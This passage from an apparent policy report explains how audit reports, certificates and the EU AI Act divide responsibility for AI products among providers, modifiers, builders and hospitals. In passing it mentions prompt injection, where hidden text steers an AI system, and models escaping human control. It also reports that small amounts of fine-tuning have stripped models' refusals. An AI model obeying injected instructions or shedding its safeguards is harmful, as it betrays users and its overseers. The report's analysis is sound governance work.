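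A builder that relies on a master file can argue only that FDA has examined the confidential evidence and raised no objection. It cannot check whether the reviewers asked the right questions about its particular product. A nuclear regulator would not let a licensee rely on unseen evidence in this way, because a licensee must be able to challenge its contractors' data and assumptions. With a component safety case, the builder could judge the provider's evidence for itself.

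## Auditors' reports on service providers: listing the controls the customer must run

A law firm that buys a chatbot has no regulator to read the maker's confidential evidence for it, but it can ask the maker for an auditor's report. Payroll companies, data centres and other firms that serve many customers have supplied such reports for decades. An independent accounting firm examines the provider once, and every customer can use the result instead of sending its own inspectors. The report also lists the controls that customers must run themselves. A control is any routine or device that reduces a risk, such as a monthly review of who can open a database.

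### What the auditor examines

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for these System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports. According to the US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a SOC 1 report covers controls that could affect customers' financial reporting, such as a payroll company's checks on its calculations. A SOC 2 report covers controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

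Both reports come in two types. A type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a single date, which the audit firm A-LIGN's *SOC 1 vs SOC 2* compares to a snapshot. A type 2 report also tests whether the controls worked over a period, typically 6 to 12 months according to I.S. Partners, another audit firm. For example, if a provider promises to close former employees' accounts within a day, the auditor for a type 1 report checks that a suitable procedure exists. For a type 2 report, the auditor also checks when the provider closed the accounts of a sample of people who left during the period.

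A type 2 report contains the provider's description of its system, a written statement by its managers that the controls worked, and the auditor's opinion, tests and results. In a SOC 2 examination the auditor asks whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the provider kept its own commitments. A favourable opinion on a modest commitment may therefore not help a customer that needs more. Auditors can also give a favourable opinion when a few tests have failed, so customers need to read the results as well as the opinion. The Journal of Accountancy warns that customers are still responsible for the risk after they obtain a report.

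### A promise that depends on the customer

In these reports, a provider's guarantee (G) usually depends on a condition of use (A). Suppose the hospital in the triage chain keeps its patient records with an online storage provider. The provider encrypts the records and logs everyone who opens them. It wants to guarantee that only people the hospital currently authorises can read them.

Encryption protects the records if a thief steals a disk, but the system decrypts them for anyone who signs in with a valid account. The guarantee therefore depends on two things that the hospital controls:

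- **G:** only people the hospital currently authorises can read the records.
- **A:** the hospital removes leavers' accounts promptly and requires a second login factor, such as a code from a phone, so that a stolen password is not enough.

Accountants call the measures in A complementary user entity controls, where "user entity" means the customer. Open Exam Prep's *17.4 Service Organization Exceptions and User Controls* defines them as controls that the provider assumes its customers will implement. The AICPA's definition, which *Complementary User Entity Controls in SOC 2 Reports* quotes, adds that the provider needs them to meet its commitments. They serve the same purpose as the safety-related application conditions that come with railway signalling equipment.

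The first condition greatly affects how many former employees can read patient records. If 300 of the hospital's staff leave each year and their accounts stay open for 60 days on average, about 49 former employees have access at any time (300 × 60 ÷ 365). If the hospital closes each account within a day, the average falls below one. The provider can see in its log that a leaver's account opened a record, but only the hospital knows that the person has left. The compliance firm Scytale gives the example of a dismissed developer who still knows a login and uses it to delete his former employer's work.

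The hospital can easily test both conditions. It can compare its list of people who have left with the list of open accounts every week, and it can try to sign in with only a password. The provider's auditor will do neither, because the examination does not cover the hospital.

### Subcontractors inside or outside the report

The storage provider may rent its servers from a cloud company, which the AICPA calls a subservice organisation. The provider's guarantee then also depends on measures the cloud company takes, such as keeping intruders out of the data centre. These measures are called complementary subservice organisation controls.

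The provider can treat a cloud company's controls in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the provider's auditor also tests the cloud company's relevant controls, and one report covers both firms. Under the carve-out method, the report describes what the cloud company does and which controls the provider assumes that company has, but the auditor does not test them.

| Control | Who runs it | Who tests it |
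|---|---|---|
| Encrypting records and logging access | Storage provider | The provider's auditor |
| Removing leavers' accounts and requiring a second factor | Hospital | The hospital, if anyone |
| Keeping intruders out of the data centre | Cloud company | The provider's auditor if included; the cloud company's own auditor, if it has one, if carved out |

Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* describes carving out as the standard approach, because the inclusive method requires the subcontractor to let in someone else's auditor. A large cloud company has little reason to do that for every small customer. But carving out gives the hospital more work, because it must also obtain the cloud company's report and check that the cloud company's auditor tested the controls the storage provider assumed were in place. The cloud company's report will have its own list of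 customer controls, such as setting the storage to private, which the storage provider must run.

An AI product could easily involve four or five such reports. The report the hospital gets from the application builder might carve out the model provider, whose report might carve out the company that runs its servers. Each report could be accurate even if nobody had compared them.

### The months after the audit period

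A type 2 report may be out of date before a customer reads it. If it covers the year to 30 September and the customer's financial year ends on 31 December, the customer has no audited evidence for the last three months. Providers usually fill this gap with a bridge letter, in which their managers state that they know of no significant change to the controls since the period ended. The auditor does not examine the letter. Customers commonly accept a bridge letter for a gap of about three months, but for a longer gap they need a new report or their own enquiries and tests.

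A bridge letter would offer less reassurance about an AI model. A provider that replaced its model in October could truthfully write that its controls had not changed, if it had followed its usual release procedure. The hospital would not learn from the letter that the assistant now rated patients differently.

### The thefts from Snowflake's customers

Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies. In spring 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to copy data from its customers' accounts, including those of Ticketmaster and the bank Santander. Mandiant, Google's security firm, investigated the thefts with Snowflake and found that the thieves targeted accounts that did not require a second login factor or restrict where people could connect from (CyberScoop, *As many as 165 companies ‘potentially exposed’ in Snowflake-related attacks, Mandiant says*). Some of the passwords were several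 years old.

Mandiant traced every Snowflake incident it handled to customers' stolen credentials, according to ETDA, Thailand's electronic transactions agency. Snowflake's own systems had not failed. SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* explains that malware had collected the passwords from computers Snowflake did not own, some of which belonged to customers' contractors.

The 165 organisations were potentially exposed, so fewer may have lost data. More than 165 had probably not required a second factor, since a customer without one would have escaped if nobody had stolen its passwords. SOC 2 reports are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how clearly Snowflake's report set out the condition. But Snowflake had left the second factor optional, and many customers had not turned it on.

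Snowflake then gradually took over responsibility for this condition. It first let customers' administrators require a second factor. For new accounts created from October 2024, it made a second factor the default for people signing in with a password, and it planned to block all password-only sign-ins by November 2025 (Snowflake's announcement of the plan). It later postponed the deadline. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* sets the final stage for August to October 2026, more than two years after the thefts, and exempts trial accounts. Snowflake delayed because many customers had programs that signed in with a password and could not enter a code from a phone, and customers had to rewrite these programs before it could block password-only sign-ins.

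A provider should probably enforce a condition itself when it can do so at a reasonable cost, because a default protects even the customers who never read the list. Customers have to meet some conditions themselves. Snowflake could require a second login factor, but it could not know which of a customer's staff had resigned. Similarly, the builder of the triage assistant can require a nurse to confirm each rating but cannot ensure that the nurse considers it first.

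### Whether customers check, and whether auditors do

There is little evidence on how many customers read these lists. Clarence Chio, who runs a company that sells software for checking suppliers, argues that buyers demand a SOC 2 report, then relax and move on once they have it. He has a commercial interest in saying so and offers no survey, but the Snowflake thefts are consistent with his account.

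Better evidence exists for one group of professional readers, the auditors of American brokers and dealers, who use SOC reports when auditing clients' accounts. An alert from the Center for Audit Quality (2017), an American body representing audit firms, lists recurring faults. Some auditors had not obtained evidence about the subcontractors' controls that a report named as necessary. Some had not considered which period the report covered, or dealt adequately with the gap before their client's year end. The alert is old and does not show how often each fault occurred. Still, these were trained accountants whose work a regulator inspected, and a hospital's purchasing department is unlikely to read the reports more carefully.

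The audits may also be poor. The provider chooses and pays the auditor, and usually wants a clean report quickly so that it can close a sale. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that sells software for preparing for audits, of faking evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). The auditors then allegedly approved the reports without proper checks. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of the 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typing error.

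According to The American Bazaar, Delve replied that independent auditors issue the reports, not Delve, and that its supposedly fake evidence consisted of templates. Similar wording does not prove fraud, since auditors reuse standard text, but conclusions written before an auditor had seen any evidence would be much harder to explain. The AICPA says on its web page *System and Organization Controls* that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it does not name, and that it will act against any members who broke professional standards. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that if such reports are flawed, the companies that relied on them may face the liability.

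### What the audits of AI companies cover

Most audits that AI companies advertise cover security or management and do not test how a model behaves. SOC 2 comes closest to testing behaviour through its processing integrity category, which covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately. An auditor can check payroll software by recalculating a sample of payslips, but often has no agreed right answer to compare with a chatbot's advice.

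The AICPA's draft update to its SOC 2 criteria adds points on monitoring models, manipulated prompts, poisoned training data and automated decisions (Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to examinations starting on or after 31 December 2027. An auditor applying them would mainly ask whether a company monitors its model, and much less how often the model is wrong. A separate draft covers how providers describe their systems, in the part of the report that lists the controls the customer must run (O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

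#### The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold certificates, according to the think tank CEPA. CEPA adds that a certificate confirms that an organisation has a process for managing AI risks, but does not guarantee that ChatGPT will answer accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude.

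According to Nexurion's guide to the standard, the auditor certifies the management system, "not a model, not a product". The standard has 38 controls, and the company declares which apply. Anthropic (2025) likewise described its certificate as covering its AI management system, including its policies and processes for designing and deploying AI.

Certificates can still name products, but this only shows where the management system applies. Microsoft lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat as the services in scope, so a customer using another Microsoft AI product would need to check whether a certificate covers it. The standard calls for a company to allocate responsibilities between itself, its suppliers and its customers. A customer who sees only the certificate will not learn what those responsibilities are, whereas a SOC 2 report would list the customer's share.

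#### Audits that test the product

A newer standard, AIUC-1, does cover behaviour. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched it in 2025. The start-up certifies and insures AI agents, which are systems that can take actions as well as answer questions. The standard has more than 50 controls, some of them for risks that older certificates leave out, such as an agent acting without authorisation (Zeltser, *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*). Certification requires quarterly attack tests and a yearly review of the certified company's controls, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

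The accounting firm KPMG (2026) put one of its AI products through more than 900 technical tests for the AIUC-1 certificate. The tests covered invented answers, conversations in high-risk fields and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text an AI system reads. In October 2026 the AICPA and the start-up AIUC launched a joint certification that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2 (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

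An insurer that pays for failures has a reason to test thoroughly, but if it also sells certificates, it has a reason to keep its customers happy. Zeltser thinks the certificate's weight will depend on how the scheme is governed and whether buyers accept it.

If the triage assistant passed these tests, the hospital would have some evidence that it rarely invented symptoms or obeyed instructions hidden in a note. The hospital would probably not learn how often the assistant gives urgent patients over 80 too low a priority, unless the builder had asked for that test.

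## The EU AI Act: duties for models and for those who modify them

AI companies choose whether to buy the audits described above, but the European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on them. The Act requires documents, tests and reports from particular parties. Some of these resemble parts of a safety case, though the Act does not require a safety case by name.

The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the AI systems that companies build on them. The provider of a model is the organisation that develops it, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The provider can be based outside the EU. The European Commission enforces the rules for models through its AI Office.

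The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. As a rough test, it counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or can generate images or video from text. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

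### What every model provider owes

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the current text of the Act's main provision on models, gives every provider four duties:

- to keep technical documentation on the model, including how the provider trained and tested it and the results, and to supply this to the authorities on request
- to give companies that plan to build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act
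- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- to publish a summary of the content used for training

The first two duties call for one version of the evidence for the regulator and another for the customer, much as a European drug master file does, except that the AI Office might never ask for its version.

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12* says the version for builders must cover the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into and the provider's acceptable use policy. The European Commission's FAQ adds the model's architecture, the tools needed to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. Test results are not on this list. The builder of the triage assistant could argue that it needs them to understand the model's limitations, but the provider may withhold trade secrets.

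The provider would most likely put a condition of use, such as the rule that a professional must check medical answers, in its acceptable use policy. The builder would then know that it must meet the condition, but not which of the provider's safety claims depended on that condition.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights do not have to produce either set of documents unless the model poses systemic risk. The Commission's reason is that such models are already transparent. This is only partly convincing, because published weights do not reveal the provider's safety tests.

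### What Article 55 adds for the most capable models

Article 55 applies to models with "systemic risk". Such a risk is specific to the most advanced models, could significantly affect the EU market, for instance through harm to public health or security, and could spread through the value chain. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model that used fewer.

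A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has crossed the threshold or will do so. It may argue that the model does not belong in the class, but it carries the burden of proof. It cannot cite its safeguards as grounds, because the Commission considers that a dangerous model's risks still need managing even if its safeguards are good.

Providers of these models must also evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities and protect the models and the computers they run on from theft and attack.

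Under the AI Act, companies report incidents to the authorities, not to other companies in the value chain. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, note that a model provider that learns of a serious incident has no specific duty to warn other companies using the same model. Those companies don't have to tell the model provider about incidents in their own systems either. Providers of models below the systemic-risk class have no duty to report incidents, even if someone dies. If one hospital's assistant began to ignore chest pain because of a fault in the underlying model, companies with other medical products built on that model might not hear of it. This compares badly with British railways, where a company that finds a safety measure inadequate must pass on a warning.

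### How close the Model Report comes to a safety case

Providers can show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55 by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts delivered to the Commission in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow it must show that it complies in some other way. The Commission has warned that it may ask such providers for more information and more access to their models.

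The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. A company that signs it must send the AI Office a Model Report on each such model, normally by the time it places the model on the market. The contents are close to those of a safety case:

| Part of a safety case | What the Model Report must contain |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model's systemic risks are acceptable |
| Argument | A detailed justification of that claim, including the safety margins |
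| Evidence | Results of evaluations, and a description of the safeguards |
| Scope | Foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and assumptions about how others will use the model and integrate it into their systems |

The company must also update the report if it has reason to think something has seriously undermined the justification. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, and a material change in how others use the model or build it into their systems. If the company makes the change itself, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. Under the Code, safeguards should also withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, taking into account how the company distributes the model. A company that publishes its weights must therefore show more than one that keeps them on its own servers.

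Of the Act's rules for models, this comes closest to a duty to make a safety case and keep it accurate. However, the report covers only large-scale dangers, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons or escaping human control. It would probably not cover a triage assistant that underestimates how urgently elderly patients need care. The AI Office also does not have to accept the report before the company releases the model, whereas an offshore installation may not operate until regulators accept its safety case.

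The weakest point for the value chain is that the Code does not require the provider to give its full report to the builders who integrate the model. The provider tells the AI Office what it has assumed about integration, but these builders could make those assumptions false. To turn the report into a component safety case, a provider would have to send its customers at least the claims and conditions that concern them.

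The Code also divides responsibility within a signatory company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a signatory must assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Clear roles might have helped the Nimrod project team, but they do not determine what a provider owes a firm that modifies its model.

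### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act recognises that fine-tuning may create a new model but does not specify when the firm that did the fine-tuning becomes that model's provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, the firm becomes the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

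Suppose a provider trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A third of that is 10²⁵, so a modifier would have to use more than 10²⁵ operations to cross the line. Providers often keep the original figure secret. If the modifier cannot be expected to know it and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal or indicative threshold:

| What the modifier knows | Line for the modification |
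|---|---|
| The original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁵ |
| Only that the original has systemic risk | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ (a third of 10²⁵) |
| Only that the original is general-purpose, without systemic risk | About 3.3 × 10²² (a third of 10²³) |

For this model, a modifier that does not know the original figure faces a line three times lower than one that does.

#### How far below the line ordinary fine-tuning falls

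The guidelines include a formula for estimating the computing used to train many large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) processed in training. The model in the example might have 400 billion parameters and 12.5 trillion training tokens, which gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.25 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

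Suppose the fine-tuning firm in the triage chain has 100 million tokens of medical text, about 75 million words, and trains the model on all of it three times, for a total of 300 million tokens. This takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10⁸) = 7.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The line of 10²⁵ is about 14,000 times higher, and the fallback is more than 4,000 times higher. To reach the line, the firm would need to train on more than 4 trillion tokens, a third as many as the original provider used.

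For models with systemic risk, the Commission also counts the computing used to generate private training data, including examples that the firm discards. Suppose the firm used the same model to write a billion tokens of imaginary patient notes and kept the best tenth. Generating text takes about a third as many operations per token as training on it, so writing the notes would add about 8 × 10²⁰ operations. The total would roughly double but would still be less than one six-thousandth of the threshold.

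The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently cross the line. It expects more to do so as modifiers use more computing.

#### Whose modification it is

A firm that fine-tunes a model through the provider's online service may not count as the modifier. The Commission decides this case by case, and control of the model's weights may be an important factor. If the weights never leave the provider's servers, the Commission might treat the change as the provider's own.

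Orrick's *Guidelines on the scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) stresses that a provider's own later changes never create a new model under the guidelines. The Commission counts everything from the start of the main training run as one model, including changes that another firm makes on the provider's behalf. The one-third test therefore does not apply to the provider, however much computing it adds. The provider must still keep the documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, continue to assess the risks. But a builder cannot assume that the model it is using is unchanged since testing merely because the law treats it as the same model.

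### What the modifier owes

A modifier that becomes a provider must comply with Article 53, but only for its own modification. It must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and public summary cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there, unless an open-source exemption applies. These duties resemble those under a supplemental type certificate in aviation, except that an aircraft modifier must show that the altered product is safe, whereas Article 53 mainly requires documents.

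If the original model has systemic risk, the Act presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55. The guidelines limit the modifier's Article 53 duties to the modification but do not repeat that limit for Article 55. The limit would be hard to apply to Article 55 in practice, because the modifier has to test the whole model. New training may make the model more useful for cyberattacks only when combined with capabilities it already had.

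#### Changes below the line

Most firms that fine-tune models will never become providers, and the guidelines do not specify who must document their changes. The law firm Orrick infers in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the duty stays with the original provider. But the Act does not require the modifier to tell the provider what it has done, so Orrick advises providers to write a disclosure duty into their contracts, along with a right to audit the modifier, limits on the kind of fine-tuning allowed, and compensation if the modifier's breach leads to a fine.

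A provider that licenses its model commercially can do much of this by contract. Contracts work less well for open-source models, because a provider that restricts modification may lose its exemption from the documentation duties. The Commission does allow proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights.

Orrick also identifies two ways a firm below the one-third threshold might still become a provider. It could release the modified model under its own name or trademark, or it could make a series of small modifications that together exceed the threshold, since the guidelines do not specify whether these add up. Orrick advises firms to keep a running total.

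In the triage chain, the builder might therefore receive the provider's documentation of the original model and nothing about the medical fine-tuning. The rules on systems may fill part of this gap. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a firm whose modification makes a system high-risk may become that system's provider under Article 25. Otherwise, the builder has to obtain the fine-tuning firm's test results by contract.

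#### When the original provider stays out of Europe

A builder can also become the provider of a model it has not changed, though not in every case. Suppose an American company supplies its model to an American builder, which puts it into a triage assistant and sells the assistant to a French hospital. The Commission considers the model to be on the EU market from the time of that sale, and the provider is the company that trained the model.

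The developer can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally ruling out use of its model in the EU, including in systems meant for the EU. If the builder sells the assistant in France anyway, the builder becomes the model's provider. It would apparently owe the full documentation, because it hasn't modified the model and so the duty can't be limited to a modification. A builder that has never seen the training data could hardly produce that documentation without the developer's help, so its realistic choices would be to negotiate with the developer, use another model or stay out of the EU.

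### Whether computing measures the right thing

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's capabilities, but prefers it to a long list of abilities to test because companies can estimate it fairly easily. It sets the threshold for modifications as a fraction of the original model's training compute because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more operations. A fixed threshold would cover modest changes to large models and miss extensive changes to small ones.

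The Commission also explains why the modifier is responsible above the threshold. Such a large modification probably uses a lot of new data, which matters for copyright, and probably changes the model enough that authorities and builders need to know. For a model with systemic risk, the Commission adds that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a modification would change the risk.

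Meyers and colleagues criticise the thresholds of 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations, though not the one-third test in particular. They argue that companies and regulators will spend their time counting operations, or gaming the count, when they should be examining what models can do. They also note that developers increasingly improve models with methods that need little computing, such as distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on a large model's outputs. Amazon and Microsoft, which both have an interest in how the Act treats models, were among the project's supporters, but this does not affect whether the argument is sound.

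The objection is stronger for modifications. More computing tends to make a model more capable, so 10²⁵ operations is at least a plausible sign of a powerful model, but a modifier can make a model more dangerous without making it more capable. Researchers have removed models' refusals with very small amounts of fine-tuning, which the one-third test would miss. The test would also miss a modification of the example model that used 9 × 10²⁴ operations, although that is 90 times the amount that ordinarily marks a model as general-purpose.

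The Commission could reply that the one-third test is only indicative, and that a small modification would still be a "significant change" if it greatly increased systemic risk. The wording of the guidelines supports this. However, in its answers to common questions, the Commission says that modifiers become providers specifically when they exceed one third. A small firm below that threshold would reasonably conclude from that page that it had no duties.

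The test is probably defensible as a way to spare thousands of small firms from paperwork, but it is a poor way to decide whose safety argument needs re-examining. To decide that, a regulator could require even a small modifier to repeat a short set of safety tests and send the results to the provider and the builder. This would add some work for the modifier, but much less than a provider's full duties would.

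### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

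The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, companies that build systems on other firms' models. The Act lets these companies complain if a model provider breaks its duties, so the triage builder could report a provider that refused to supply adequate documentation.

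In September, after OpenAI disclosed incidents involving its AI agents, a Commission spokesman warned that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if these fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Limited capacity may also constrain the Office, since the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

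The procedure for fines is still developing. In October, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) described draft rules that would give the Commission five years to fine a provider. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years.

The Commission may also change the thresholds. An internal note listed a review of them among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). As of April, it had not committed to updating the systemic-risk threshold, although observers expected tens of models to pass it within months (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Raising that threshold would also raise the fallback threshold for modifiers, which is set at a third of it. For example, if the Commission raised the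 systemic-risk threshold to 10²⁶, a firm modifying a systemic-risk model without knowing its training compute could use ten times as much compute as now before it counted as a provider under the indicative test.

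## The EU AI Act: duties for high-risk systems and how they change hands

The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems deal with the risk that the triage assistant puts elderly patients in the wrong queue. These rules apply to finished products rather than the models inside them. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models would not require anyone to check for this error.

A system can be high-risk because an EU product law listed in Annex I of the Act covers it and requires an outside assessment, as happens with many medical devices. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III. These purposes include ranking job applicants, grading students and triaging patients in emergency healthcare, so the triage assistant would be high-risk even if it were not a medical device.

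These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It was officially adopted on 8 July and came into force on 27 July.

### What the provider and the deployer owe

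The Act defines the provider of a high-risk system much as it defines the provider of a model, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the full wording. In the triage chain, the application builder is the provider.

Before selling the assistant, the builder must set up a risk management process and judge that the remaining risks are acceptable. It must use suitable data, test for accuracy and robustness, design the product so that people can oversee it, and write instructions for the hospital. It must also produce technical documentation showing that the assistant meets the Act's requirements. A conformity assessment formally checks compliance, after which the builder signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the assistant, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* sets out. After the sale, the builder must monitor the assistant under a written plan, correct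 faults and report serious incidents.

The technical documentation is the closest thing to a safety case in these rules, but it only has to show that the system meets a list of requirements. The risk management duty brings the rules closer to requiring a safety case, because the builder must identify foreseeable risks and justify accepting those that remain.

Most providers of Annex III systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, and only biometric systems might need an outside assessor. If the triage assistant is also a medical device, the builder must follow the medical device procedure. For software that guides treatment, that procedure usually involves an independent body.

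The hospital is the deployer. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* lists its duties, which include:

- using the assistant according to the builder's instructions
- assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- making sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitoring the assistant and keeping the logs under its control for at least six months
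- telling patients that it is using the assistant to help make decisions about them

If the hospital has reason to think the assistant may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, the hospital must stop using it and tell the builder and the regulator. After a serious incident, the hospital must tell the builder first and then the authorities.

These are mainly duties to operate the system safely. Unlike the NHS standard DCB0160, the Act does not require the hospital to argue that its own use is safe. The closest requirement is that a public hospital must assess the assistant's effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must cover the risks of harm and the hospital's plans for human oversight.

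#### Why the instructions matter so much

The builder passes a condition of use to the hospital mainly by putting it in the instructions. In the earlier example, the builder's safety claim held only if nurses caught at least 85% of the ratings that were too low. If the instructions include that figure and explain how to measure it, the hospital has to monitor it. If they require only that a trained nurse confirm each rating, the hospital could comply while its nurses missed half the errors.

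Six months of logs may not be enough to check the 85% figure. Suppose the hospital sees 3,000 urgent patients a year. The assistant underrates 2% of them, or about 30 in six months. Nurses who just met the 85% condition would miss four or five of those 30. If they missed seven, the hospital could not tell whether they were falling short or had been unlucky. The builder would do better to ask for longer records.

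### Three ways to become the provider

The provider's duties can pass to another party after the system is on the market. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the European Commission's online copy of the current text, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, although a contract may allocate the duties differently
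- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that leaves it high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

None of these requires training a model. A hospital could become the provider of a triage system by putting its own logo on it, whereas the test in the Commission's guidelines on models is whether the modifier used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

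#### What makes a modification substantial

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment. It must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment. EU product guidance allows the new provider to reuse earlier tests of anything the change did not affect, much as an aircraft modifier can.

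In June 2026, the Brussels think tank CERRE published two papers on these rules, both by Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems at the University of Regensburg. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave the series support or input. The papers state that the views are the author's own and that these companies bear no responsibility for them.

In one example, a retailer buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then starts using it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. If the vendor's assessment did not anticipate these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification.

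Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the unchanged system for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings screen. Any of these could change who gets an interview. CERRE also describes linked hospital systems in which an update to one can disturb the others without being a substantial modification of any of them.

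Because the test depends on what the original provider foresaw, that provider can influence who takes on the provider's duties later. If it assesses its triage assistant for use with both adults and children, and for retraining within stated limits, it has more to prove at the start, but its customers can then make those changes without becoming providers themselves. Assessing only one narrow use is less work for the original provider but leaves its customers to reassess almost any change.

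Several minor updates may also add up to a substantial modification. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider checking for this periodically, much as the FAA considers earlier changes to an aircraft.

### What the former provider and the suppliers must hand over

When the duties pass to a new provider under the AI Act, the old one stops being the provider of that particular system but must help the new one. In aviation, by contrast, the manufacturer keeps its duties for the original design after another firm alters the aircraft. The Omnibus made the former AI provider's duty to help more specific and changed the rule on companies that supply parts of a high-risk system.

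| Subject | Original wording | Wording since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the former provider | Necessary information, reasonably expected technical access and other assistance | The same, expressly including, where relevant, sufficient technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing |
| Former provider that clearly ruled out high-risk use | The paragraph does not apply, so it need not hand over documentation | The same, with an express statement that it need not cooperate either |
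| Suppliers that need a written agreement with the provider | Those supplying AI systems, tools, services, components or processes | The same, with AI models added by name |
| Fines | Article 25 was not on the list of breaches with an EU-wide maximum fine | Breaches of both duties are on the list |

The addition of failure modes is probably the most useful change. Technical documentation can show that a system passed its tests without describing where it tends to fail, and a new provider needs to know those weaknesses before designing its own tests. The wording covers only failures the former provider already knows about.

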